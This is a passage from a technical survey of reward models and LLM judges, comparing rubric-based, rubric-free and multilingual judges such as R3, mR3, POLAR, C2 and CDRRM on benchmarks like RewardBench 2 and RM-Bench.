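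A good test of R3 would combine these ideas, using pairs of answers that people had ranked under two opposed rubrics, without the obvious verbal clues of the pizza essays. Each pair would appear in both orders, and a reworded version of each rubric would show whether verdicts also change when they shouldn't. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a useful rule to models that learn a user's taste from examples. It counts a flip only if the original prediction was correct, so a model that was wrong at first gets no credit for changing its answer by chance.

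Qwen3-14B without R3's training should be given the same test. It can probably follow many rubrics already, and most of R3's training used rubrics without criteria. R3 might be better than its base model at finding errors in code but worse at following an unusual rubric. R3's models and the pairs from Pitis and colleagues are public, so a first version of this experiment would require few resources.

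### Someone still has to write the rubric

A judge that follows every rubric perfectly is only as good as the rubric it receives. Pitis and colleagues express this as a limit on the judge's error. Let $\Delta$ be how much better one answer really is than another for a particular user, and $\hat\Delta$ the judge's estimate. If $c$ is the criterion that captures what the user wants and $\hat c$ is the criterion the judge receives, then

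$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\;\le\;|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c|+|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error that remains when the judge has the right criterion. The second is how far the judge's estimate moves when it is given a different criterion. Training on opposed rubrics reduces the first term but can increase the second, because a judge that responds strongly to criteria also does so when the criterion is wrong.

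Guessing the right criterion is difficult. Pitis and colleagues asked GPT-4 to suggest a criterion for each of 1,000 conversations in which people had chosen between two answers. The suggestions raised their model's agreement with people only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had chosen, agreement rose to 90.9%. That figure is inflated, since the criterion could reveal the choice, but it suggests that finding the criterion is a large part of the difficulty in predicting people's choices.

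Wang, Zeng and colleagues chose a suitable principle for each category of their benchmarks. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, their fast model's score on JudgeBench, a test of difficult answer pairs, fell from 76.3 to 70.9. The higher score therefore depended partly on the researchers' choice of principles. The wording of the principles also matters. Yu, Zeng and colleagues found that principles with clear priorities and structured rules gave better results on RM-Bench.

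A rubric-agnostic model also does not add criteria missing from a rubric. A judge that applied the original four criteria for the ibuprofen question exactly would still give full marks to the answer with the false dose. R3 might use its own medical knowledge to detect the error and lower the score. That score would be better, but it would not follow from the rubric.

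## Reward models without a rubric, and the effect of adding one

A rubric-free reward model would score the two ibuprofen answers using only what it learned in training. It might penalise the false dose even though nobody had anticipated dose errors, or it might score the answer with the false dose higher because that answer is long and thorough. Researchers can infer the model's standard only from which answers it scores higher.

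### What a scalar preference model picks up

The labels used to train a Bradley–Terry model record which answer annotators preferred but not why, so any feature that often accompanies the preferred answer helps reduce the loss. Suppose annotators chose the longer answer in 60% of the training pairs, and the model could measure only length. It would learn to score the longer answer higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. The annotators may have had good reasons, since longer answers often contain more, but the model would give the same advantage to an answer that was longer only because of padding. A real model measures much more than length, so this advantage matters most when two answers would otherwise score similarly.

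The hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, show how much this can matter. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, list the scores of several scalar models from before 2025:

| Scalar model | Parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 95.1 | 91.8 | 44.8 |
| Skywork | 8 billion | 92.5 | 89.0 | 46.6 |
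| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 90.2 | 82.6 | 50.7 |
| SteerLM | 70 billion | 88.8 | 48.3 | 54.3 |

Among these four models, those with higher RewardBench scores did worse on the hard comparisons. INF-ORM had the highest RewardBench score but scored 47 points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so using a large model did not prevent the drop. The RewardBench scores probably partly reflect a bias towards elaborate answers rather than good judgement.

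Newer scalar models are much better. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an RM-Bench average of 96.0 for the best second-generation Skywork model, which has 8 billion parameters. Because the average weights easy, normal and hard comparisons equally, the model's accuracy on hard comparisons must be at least 88%. A model can evidently learn to look past length and Markdown without written criteria, though RM-Bench doesn't test for other surface cues.

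It is harder to show that a reward model's preference for style passes to the policy. Xie and colleagues compared policies on Arena-Hard with and without a statistical correction for style. The correction lowered the win rate of a policy trained on the older Skywork's labels from 55.1% to 50.3%, which they take as a sign that Skywork rewards verbosity. But it lowered the same policy's win rate before this training even more, from 51.3% to 42.8%, so training on Skywork's labels seems to have made the policy less dependent on style. Training on labels from a judge with a rubric gave a higher corrected win rate of 57.0%.

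### POLAR and its reference answer

Scalar models start from human preferences. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for a starting point that doesn't depend on any particular idea of quality. They point out that every criterion has an opposite that reverses the ranking, so nobody could train a model on all possible criteria. Their reward model, POLAR (from "Policy Discriminative Learning"), first learns to tell whether two answers came from the same language model.

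They motivate this by rearranging the formula for the policy $\pi^*$ that the usual training objective would ideally produce from a starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The reward for an answer is high if the best policy would write it much more often than the starting policy does. One could therefore score an answer by how much it resembles the work of the policy one wants. The formula doesn't prove that POLAR's training measures this, because POLAR sees single answers and never the policies' probabilities.

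In pre-training, language models from a large and varied pool answer the same prompt. Two answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, come from one model and a third, $b$, comes from another. POLAR scores the pair from the same model and the mixed pair, and training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(x,a_1,a_2)-s(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the gap between the scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Nobody labels anything, and it makes no difference which answer is best. Dou and colleagues call this stage "criterion-agnostic". The term is easy to confuse with "rubric-agnostic", but POLAR never takes a rubric. Nor does the lack of criteria guarantee that POLAR ignores surface cues, since two language models may differ as much in style as in competence.

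The second stage adds human preferences. One policy writes three answers to a prompt, and people rank them. Training uses the same loss, with the best answer as $a_1$, the second-best as $a_2$ and the worst as $b$. POLAR learns to treat the best answer as more similar to the second-best than to the worst, so its measure of similarity now reflects people's rankings.

To score an answer, POLAR needs the prompt and a reference answer to compare it with. Much of the scoring standard therefore comes from the reference, which a user can replace each time without retraining the model. POLAR might rank two answers one way with a terse reference and the opposite way with a detailed one. An ordinary scalar model can't do this unless its prompt changes. But a reference is only an example, and it doesn't show which of its qualities matter. If an answer is correct but differs from the reference in style,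 POLAR's parameters determine how much its score drops.

The accuracy tests suit this design. On RMB, a benchmark of 3,162 questions, Dou and colleagues gave POLAR the top-ranked answer as the reference and had it choose between the second and third. They tested ordinary reward models both with and without the reference in the prompt and kept each model's better result. The 7-billion-parameter POLAR reached 81.0% on science and technology tasks, against 54.8% for the best of the others, and 85.5% on creative writing, against 57.9%. These are among its largest leads. Its average lead over WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter preference model, was 5.8 points.

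Dou and colleagues then trained four policies and tested them on 20 benchmarks. The average for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 47.4 to 56.3 with POLAR and to 49.6 with WorldPM. WorldPM had no reference answers in these runs, so the gap could come from the references rather than from POLAR's pre-training. A further experiment with another policy, InternLM3-8B, separates the two:

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
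|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Ordinary preference training | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| The same, with reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| POLAR: references and pre-training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pre-training contributed more than the references at both sizes. Imitating the references also improved the policies little, leaving InternLM3-8B at 56.4, so POLAR gets something from the references that imitation does not.

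The versions of POLAR without pre-training were competitive in the accuracy tests but worse at training policies. A team that compared reward models only by preference accuracy might have dropped the pre-training as unnecessary.

Larger versions of POLAR should be better at distinguishing between policies. In tests with five models of up to a billion parameters, the validation loss followed $0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by about 9%. This loss measures how well POLAR recognises which answers come from the same model, so the formula doesn't predict how much better policies trained with it would be.

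### Models that write their own criteria

POLAR's user has to find a good reference answer for every prompt. Other systems generate the criteria themselves, so they need only the prompt and the answers.

RM-R1, from 2025, first classifies the prompt. For a conversation, it writes a weighted rubric and compares the answers against it. For a maths or coding problem, it produces its own solution and uses that to judge the answers. DeepSeek-GRM, also from 2025, writes principles for each question, then uses them to critique and score each answer. It can repeat this process several times and add up the scores, so that one bad set of principles has less effect on the total. Rubric-ARM uses separate models to write the rubric and judge the answers.

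These systems produce readable text, so they aren't rubric-free, but they don't need a rubric from the user. The criteria come from the parameters of the model that writes them, and a user who disagrees with them has no obvious way to object.

In the comparison by Liu, Yan and colleagues, RM-R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 70.4 on the hard part of RM-Bench, and DeepSeek-GRM with 27 billion scored 57.0. Both did better than the four scalar models above. This doesn't show that the rubrics helped, because both systems also reason at length before giving a verdict. Finding the effect of a rubric requires testing the same judge with and without it. The R3 experiment without rubrics isn't such a test, because it changed the model's training.

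### The same judge with and without a rubric

Four studies make the direct comparison, and they get their rubrics in different ways.

Xie and colleagues use one rubric for everything. Their method, also known as Auto-Rubric, starts from pairs of answers that people have compared. Qwen3-32B sees both answers and the label, writes criteria that explain the choice, and tests whether a judge using them picks the labelled answer. If not, it revises them, up to ten times. The method then turns each criterion into a vector and selects a varied set by maximising

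$$C=\tfrac12\log\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n}E^{\top}E\right)$$

where the columns of $E$ are the vectors of the $n$ chosen criteria and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. $C$ grows when a new criterion points in a new direction. It can fall when the criterion repeats old ones, because $n$ is in the denominator. After 70 pairs, new criteria added almost nothing. The result was about 60 criteria, which the researchers organised under five headings, such as factual accuracy, compliance with the request and clarity.

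In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) instead had a model write a checklist for each comparison after seeing both answers. They trained two judges, one built on Tulu3-8B and one on Qwen3-8B, to reason before deciding. They gave each judge a checklist from either its own base model or the larger Qwen3-32B.

*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics written from the prompt alone. It ran general models and Rubric-ARM with one common prompt instead of the prompts each system's developers recommend. This may put specialised systems at a disadvantage, although any disadvantage would apply to Rubric-ARM's judge both with and without the rubric.

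Liu, Yan and colleagues trained a rubric writer called CDRRM to compare answers closely. To create its training data, a large model described each answer's strengths and faults, quoting the relevant words, and then turned the differences into a few rules. They kept a set of rules only if a judge using it chose the answer labelled as better. They trained the writer on 3,000 such examples and gave its rules to a Qwen3-8B model they had not fine-tuned.

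All the scores in this table are from RewardBench 2, except those for CDRRM, which are from the original RewardBench:

| Study | Judge | Who wrote the rubric | Writer saw the answers | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, from 70 labelled pairs | No | 74.4 | 80.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | The same | No | 86.7 | 86.9 |
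| Kawabata and Sugawara | Tulu3-8B, trained | Tulu3-8B | Yes | 45.6 | 40.8 |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | Tulu3-8B, trained | Qwen3-32B | Yes | 45.6 | 59.6 |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | Qwen3-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B | Yes | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | Qwen3-8B, trained | Qwen3-32B | Yes | 67.6 | 73.9 |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | No | 57.0 | 50.6 |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 57.0 | 57.0 |
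| Yue and colleagues | Rubric-ARM's judge | Rubric-ARM's writer | No | 62.0 | 60.8 |
| Yue and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| Liu, Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | CDRRM | Yes | 79.7 | 90.4 |

A rubric can raise or lower the accuracy of the same model on the same benchmark by six points. Qwen3-8B did slightly better with its own checklists in one study and much worse with its own rubrics in another.

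Auto-Rubric's results vary more than Xie and colleagues suggest when they write that rubric guidance consistently improves every judge. With the same rubric, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on RM-Bench fell from 87.7 to 83.2. On RewardBench 2, a hand-written judging prompt taken from Arena-Hard did better than the learned rubric for two of the three smaller Qwen judges, although the learned rubric did better on average over four benchmarks. For Qwen3-32B, about 1.4 of the 6.7 points gained came from "ties", a small set of questions with several equally good answers. The other studies left this set out.

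Xie and colleagues also stress that 70 pairs were enough for Qwen3-8B to beat a second-generation Skywork model of the same size, which was trained on 26 million. The comparison doesn't count the training that had already made Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B capable judges. It also covers only one Skywork model, and the best Skywork model averaged 90.9 over the four benchmarks, higher than any judge with a rubric, including Claude Sonnet 4 (88.9) and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters (89.3).

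### Differences that have nothing to do with rubrics

Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers ran their judges. Without a rubric, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 79.7 on RewardBench when Liu, Yan and colleagues tested it, 82.4 for Yue and colleagues, 89.1 for Kawabata and Sugawara, and 92.9 for Xie and colleagues. This 13-point range is larger than the effect of any rubric in the table except the one Qwen3-32B wrote for Tulu3-8B.

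Letting the judge think before it answers is one likely reason. When Yue and colleagues switched on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, its score without a rubric rose from 82.4 to 90.1. Xie and colleagues also used this mode, and on RewardBench they took a majority vote of five verdicts. With CDRRM's rules, Qwen3-8B scored 90.4, still below the score Xie and colleagues got from the same model without a rubric. Some of CDRRM's gain may therefore be achievable just by letting the judge think for longer.

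But even with thinking on, Qwen3-8B scored worse with a bad rubric. In the tests by Yue and colleagues, its own rubrics lowered its RewardBench 2 score by about seven points (67.6 to 60.6), as they had with thinking off.

The averages in that study also hide a very uneven pattern. Most of the damage is in one category:

| Judge, with the system's own rubrics | Safety | Average of the other four categories |
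|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.6 → 41.1 | 53.9 → 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 65.6 → 43.9 | 68.1 → 64.8 |
| Rubric-ARM | 62.3 → 42.7 | 61.9 → 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.0 → 60.9 | 68.3 → 70.6 |

Rubric-ARM's judge scores higher without rubrics only because of the safety questions. In the other four categories combined, the rubrics help. They may hurt on safety because a model asked to write criteria for a harmful request lists what a helpful reply would contain, and the judge then marks down the refusal. The rubrics helped most with precise instruction following, raising Rubric-ARM's score from 45.0 to 57.3. Those prompts state their requirements, so the rubric writer can copy them without knowing anything about the answers.

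### Whether the writer needs to see the answers

Yue and colleagues blame most of the failures on rubrics written from the prompt alone. They took 200 wrong verdicts from each category and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify the causes. In 34.2% of cases the rubric lacked the criterion that mattered, and in 24.1% its criteria were rigid or didn't fit the answers. They did not run the obvious control, in which the same rubric writer also sees the answers.

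Comparing across studies gives their explanation some support. Rubrics from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which saw only the prompt, did not improve Qwen3-8B's score on average. Checklists from Qwen3-32B, which saw both answers, raised its score by more than six points. The judges and prompts differed, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

Showing the rubric writer both answers also has a drawback, because the resulting rules can largely determine which answer wins before the judge receives them. One of CDRRM's examples is a request for an executive summary of a company. The correct choice is a single complete sentence, and the other answer is a long report with headings that stops in the middle of a bullet point. CDRRM's first rule is that the summary must not be cut off mid-sentence, and its second is that the summary must not contain unrequested headings or bullet points. Someone who hadn't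 seen the unfinished answer would be very unlikely to write the first rule.

The same thing may explain why Tulu3-8B gained so much from Qwen3-32B's checklists. Its accuracy on JudgeBench, which includes difficult maths and coding questions, rose from 35.8% to 59.2%. A checklist can include a question about the step where one answer goes wrong, and so pass on the larger model's verdict. Kawabata and Sugawara do not report how accurate Qwen3-32B would have been as the judge, which would help to show how much of the gain comes from having criteria.

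None of this is a problem when choosing between two answers, but it can be in training. A policy in GRPO may write 16 answers to a prompt, and rules made to separate one pair may not help judge the other 14.

### Whether good rubrics are the answer

Kawabata and Sugawara explain the mixed results by the quality of the rubrics. From the hard part of RM-Bench, they chose 300 comparisons for which the base model had written at least one good checklist and one bad one, according to GPT-5:

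| Checklist given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The judges clearly responded to the checklists' content. However, GPT-5 rated a checklist partly by how well it distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, so a "good" checklist was to some extent one that pointed to the right answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that misleading checklists make judging worse than that well-written ones improve it.

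Their solution is to teach the judge to reject bad checklists. For each training pair, the base model writes 16, and the researchers measure how each one changes its preference for the right answer:

$$m(r)=\log P(\text{right}\mid r)-\log P(\text{wrong}\mid r)$$

A checklist counts as helpful if $m(r)$ is positive and higher than without a checklist, and as misleading if $m(r)$ is negative and lower than without one. The researchers train a writer with DPO to produce helpful checklists. They train the judge with GRPO to assess whether a checklist is helpful before giving its verdict. If the judge labels the checklist misleading, the system runs it again without one.

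C2 raised the average score on four benchmarks from 55.0 to 58.3 for the judge built on Tulu3-8B and from 74.7 to 78.5 for the one built on Qwen3-8B. It uses about two and a half times as much text per verdict as an ordinary judge, but it stayed two to three points ahead when the ordinary judge used the same amount of text on repeated votes. When nine in ten rubrics were bad, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was about 70% with C2, against 52% for a judge that had no way to reject them. Replacing the critical judge with an ordinary one lowered accuracy more than replacing the trained rubric writer, so a large part of C2's advantage comes from the judge's ability to ignore bad rubrics.

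That skill could be a fault in a rubric-agnostic model. C2 learns to reject any checklist that leads to a different choice from the one preferred in its training data. If a user wanted blunt answers and supplied a rubric for bluntness, a judge trained this way might classify the rubric as misleading and rely instead on the preferences it learned in training.

### Lists, workflows and labelled examples

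Another explanation, from Yue and colleagues, is that a list of criteria is the wrong format. A judge usually applies each item separately and unconditionally, and it is hard to specify in a list that the judge should check the facts first and consider style only if they are correct. They propose replacing the rubric with an "evaluation skill", a page of guidance that sets out a procedure and principles for a whole category of prompts. A language model drafts several procedures from 100 labelled cases, keeps those that give the most accurate verdicts, and then adds principles.

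The skills raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 from 57.0 to 70.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3 to 86.8. But the format doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gains. Guidance that consisted only of principles brought Qwen3-8B to 69.8, and did slightly better than the full skill on the original RewardBench. Similarly, when Xie and colleagues replaced their five headings with a flat list, Qwen3-32B's score fell by only about one point.

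Some rubrics help even though they were written without access to the answers under comparison, so lack of access also can't fully explain why others fail. The skills and Auto-Rubric's criteria were both finished before the test began, and both raised accuracy. Researchers had fitted both to labelled comparisons and kept what predicted the labels. CDRRM and C2 selected their training rubrics the same way. A rubric that a model writes for itself from the prompt adds no information about what the annotators wanted, which may be why it so often fails to help.

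If this is right, some of the gain comes from learning patterns specific to one set of labels. Yue and colleagues drew their 100 cases from the same benchmark categories they tested on. A skill developed for factual questions raised accuracy on them by 23 points, but the skill developed for staying on topic lowered it by 21. On HealthBench questions, the skills significantly improved only one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Auto-Rubric is more reassuring because its 70 pairs came from a different dataset.

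### A preference for machine prose

Comparing a judge's choices with benchmark labels can't reveal a bias that both share. Meta's "unslop" study, from September 2026, gave judges expert-written sections of research papers, each paired with an AI-written alternative. The judges preferred the AI version in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons, and adding a standard rubric strengthened that preference.

Such a preference isn't always a mistake, because a language model can sometimes write a clearer paragraph than an expert. The study's human check has only 38 judgements, too few to establish how often the preference was a mistake. With that sample, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Even so, the study gives reason not to treat either kind of judge as neutral. Rubrics often include clear structure and full coverage as criteria, and language models produce both easily,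 so a policy trained on these verdicts could move further from expert writing while its score went up.

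## Generalisation to new tasks, languages and policies

A judge that prefers machine prose can still do well on a benchmark where language models wrote all the answers. That accuracy might not carry over to answers from human experts. Papers often say that a reward model "generalises" when it scores well on a test outside its training data, but this can mean at least five things:

| What is new | Example | Evidence it needs |
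|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Another medical question, for a model trained on medical questions | Prompts that appear in no training set |
| The domain | Legal questions, for a model trained on chat and code | A whole domain kept out of training |
| The output format | A true-or-false verdict, from a model trained to compare pairs | The same answers judged in each format |
| The language | A question and rubric in Telugu | Separate results for each language |
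| The policy | Answers written after hundreds of steps of training | New labels for answers from several stages of training |

An average score can hide a failure on a particular task, language or policy. A judge that is right 90% of the time in 22 languages and 50% in one more still averages 88%. Malik and colleagues trained two scalar reward models from the same starting model on different preference data. Their averages on RewardBench 2 were close, at 63.5% and 66.7%, but the model with the lower average was 11 points better at detecting factual errors, and the other was 22 points better at recognising off-topic answers.

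### New prompts and new domains

About 70% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts come from people's unreleased conversations with language models. Malik and colleagues also checked for overlap with twenty common benchmarks, so a reward model is unlikely to have seen these prompts in training.

Three of the six domains update parts of the original RewardBench: maths, safety, and "focus", which tests whether an answer stays on topic. The other three are new. Factuality uses answers with subtle errors, and precise instruction following uses requests such as answering without the letter u. "Ties" uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than any gap among the right answers.

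The scalar model INF-ORM fell from 95.1 on RewardBench to 76.5 on RewardBench 2. Some of this drop comes from the format, which requires a model to beat three wrong answers instead of one. If a model beats any one wrong answer 95.1% of the time and its errors are independent, it beats all three $0.951^3 = 86\%$ of the time, which would account for about half of the drop. Its errors probably overlap, so the format would explain less.

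The drop was also very uneven, as these results from 2025 show:

| Reward model | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |

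INF-ORM is excellent on safety and poor at checking precise instructions. Skywork-V2 has the best average, but Gemini is 12 points better at maths.

Rubric-free models have the stronger record on new prompts in familiar domains, since a small scalar model ranked first on them. This doesn't show that a rubric-agnostic model would do worse, because Gemini had only a general judging prompt and R3 is not among the leading models in the paper's table.

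A reward model's score also depends heavily on the language model it is built on. With the same preference data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training scored 64.9. In maths, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6, slightly better than one built on a Llama model ten times its size. A reward model may therefore do well in a new domain only because its starting model was already good in that domain.

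A fair test for new domains would train two copies of one language model on the same labels, only one of them with rubrics, and keep a whole domain out of the training data. In the closest experiment discussed so far, removing rubrics from R3's training lowered accuracy on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, from 91.9 to 85.1. But the test prompts may still have contained rubrics, and BBH was not chosen as a held-out domain for this comparison. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which uses an unmodified judge with principles that people can edit, cites earlier work to warn that scalar models can fail outside their training data. That warning is a reason to run the test, but the evidence on new domains so far favours neither models trained with rubrics nor models trained without them.

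### New output formats

A scalar model's scores can rank any set of answers, but someone has to choose a threshold to turn them into true-or-false verdicts. A rubric-agnostic model can take the verdict format as part of its instructions, although many models with customisable rubrics are less flexible. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) tested a multilingual successor to R3 on seven benchmarks. They left the Prometheus models out of three of these because those models support only rubrics with scores from 1 to 5.

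A rubric-agnostic model can accept several scoring formats without being accurate in all of them, so each format needs its own accuracy test. R3's 14B LoRA model was better than the 8B model at comparing two answers but worse at scoring one. Malik and colleagues found a related problem when they asked general language models to rate each answer from 1 to 10. The models often gave several answers the same rating, which leaves GRPO with no difference between those answers to learn from.

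### How mR3 learned to judge in 72 languages

Anugraha and colleagues started with more than 3 million examples in 125 languages, including votes on chatbot answers, safety labels, and questions about general knowledge, maths and code. GPT-4.1 wrote an English rubric for each example that lacked one. The pairwise rubrics list factors such as safety, helpfulness and relevance in order of importance, so they give more guidance than R3's templates.

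GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, then judged every example in three ways:

- with the instructions, rubric and reasoning in English
- with the instructions and rubric in the language of the input, and the reasoning in English
- with everything in the language of the input.

The researchers kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct. They also dropped any example that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B judged correctly all five times. This left 441,199 examples, from which they chose 100,000, favouring the harder ones.

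The resulting data covers 72 languages very unevenly. Eight languages with plenty of digital text supply 61% of the examples, and another 18 supply 34%. The 22 least represented languages, including Klingon, have only 34 examples in total, so in practice mR3 learned from about 50 languages. The filter may have made the imbalance worse, since it removes examples in languages where the teacher model makes mistakes.

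The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and verdicts. With the 4B model, they also tried changing one part of the method at a time:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 79.6 |
| 100,000 examples, easiest first | 82.1 |
| The same examples in random order | 81.7 |
| English examples first, each part from easy to hard | 80.3 |
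| 50,000 examples | 80.6 |
| 10,000 examples | 80.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B as the teacher | 78.2 |

The order of the examples made little difference, except that the average was lower when English came first and each part ran from easy to hard. When English came first and each part ran from hard to easy, the average was 81.6, about the same as with random order. The teacher mattered most, and with the weaker teacher the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

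### How much of mR3's score comes from its base model

Averages over four preference benchmarks, two of them multilingual, one in English and one in Indonesian, show how much the training added:

| Base model | Untrained | After mR3 training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 63.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 76.5 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.4 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9 | 85.0 |

Qwen3-14B without mR3's training beat two other models of the same size that had completed it, so the choice of base model mattered more than training on 100,000 examples. The gains in the table may be slightly too large, because the researchers evaluated the model after each pass through the data and reported the best result.

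The paper emphasises that mR3-Qwen3-14B beats its teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, which is up to nine times larger. The margin is 0.9 points on these four benchmarks, but Qwen3-14B was only 0.2 points behind the teacher before mR3 training. The teacher stayed about a point ahead on each of the other three benchmarks, which test regional knowledge, maths and toxic text detection.

The largest gain for Qwen3-14B was in detecting toxic text in 27 languages. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 78.4 to 90.2. About half of the training examples were about safety, so one would expect the most improvement here. However, the older Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 91.3 without this training, higher than every mR3 model, so the training seems to have corrected a weakness of Qwen3.

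These tests also make R3's gains look smaller. In R3's own paper, training raised Qwen3-4B's RewardBench score from 81.8 to 87.5. But in the mR3 study, Anugraha and colleagues measured 88.0 for the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the gain disappears. The new prompt describes what to look for, which may have helped the untrained model. Across the four preference benchmarks, the 14B LoRA version of R3 averaged 83.9, the same as its base model. It was better on the English benchmark and slightly worse on the other three, so R3's English training didn't carry over to other languages.

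### Reasoning in English or in the user's language

INCLUDE, a set of multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge in 44 languages, shows how the language of the reasoning affects accuracy. The table gives results for the 4B model, with languages grouped by how much digital text exists in them:

| Model and language of reasoning | High (6 languages) | Medium (31) | Low (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
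| Untrained, English | 68.1 | 59.9 | 59.3 |
| mR3, English | 69.4 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| Untrained, language of the question | 56.7 | 45.0 | 42.6 |
| mR3, language of the question | 68.4 | 58.0 | 56.3 |

Training improved reasoning in the language of the question far more than reasoning in English, but reasoning in English was still better in every group. Anugraha and colleagues report that mR3 reasoning in the language of the question beats the base model reasoning in English on average across their benchmarks. In this table, it does so only for the high-resource languages.

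In the medium-resource languages of m-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, switching the instructions and rubric from English to the language of the question lowered the untrained 4B model's accuracy from 84.1 to 81.0, while mR3's stayed at 87.5. This is probably mR3's most useful result for rubric-agnostic judging, since people can write criteria in their own language without losing accuracy. A user who writes a rubric in Hindi or Indonesian doesn't necessarily need the model to reason in that language too.

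The mR3 evaluation also covered four languages that were absent from the training data: Telugu, Albanian, Malayalam and Nepali. When the 14B model reasoned in these languages, training raised its INCLUDE score from 49.4 to 64.4. This gain is weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears, because the untrained model already scored 66.4 when it reasoned in English. Most of the knowledge was there before training, and mR3 became better at using it in other languages. In one Telugu maths problem, the untrained model kept repeating that it would think clearly and never did the calculation.

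Translating the teacher's English reasoning worked much less well than having the teacher reason in the language of the question. On the same four languages, the 4B model's score rose from 38.8 to 54.4 when the teacher reasoned in that language, but only to 40.2 with translations.

Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the models' reasoning on scales from 1 to 3. The average score for factual correctness rose from 2.06 for the untrained 14B model to 2.78 for mR3. The evidence for unseen languages is weaker because each had only one annotator and 15 examples. Factual correctness rose from 1.8 to 2.9 in Albanian but stayed at 2.5 in Telugu.

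These results do not show whether a rubric helps in a new language, because Anugraha and colleagues did not train a multilingual version without rubrics. They also compared mR3 only with other generative reward models, so the evidence for new languages favours neither generative nor scalar models. Much of mR3's performance comes from Qwen3.

### Answers from a policy that training has changed

Preference benchmarks contain answers that other language models wrote before the test. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing, so it may start to produce answers unlike any in the benchmark. In best-of-n selection, a fixed policy writes several answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

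Malik and colleagues tested both uses. For best-of-n, Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. The researchers used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models answered most prompts correctly, so their answers differed little in quality. RewardBench 2 is therefore a good guide to best-of-n selection when the answers vary in quality.

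They then used 17 scalar reward models to train the same policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
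| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

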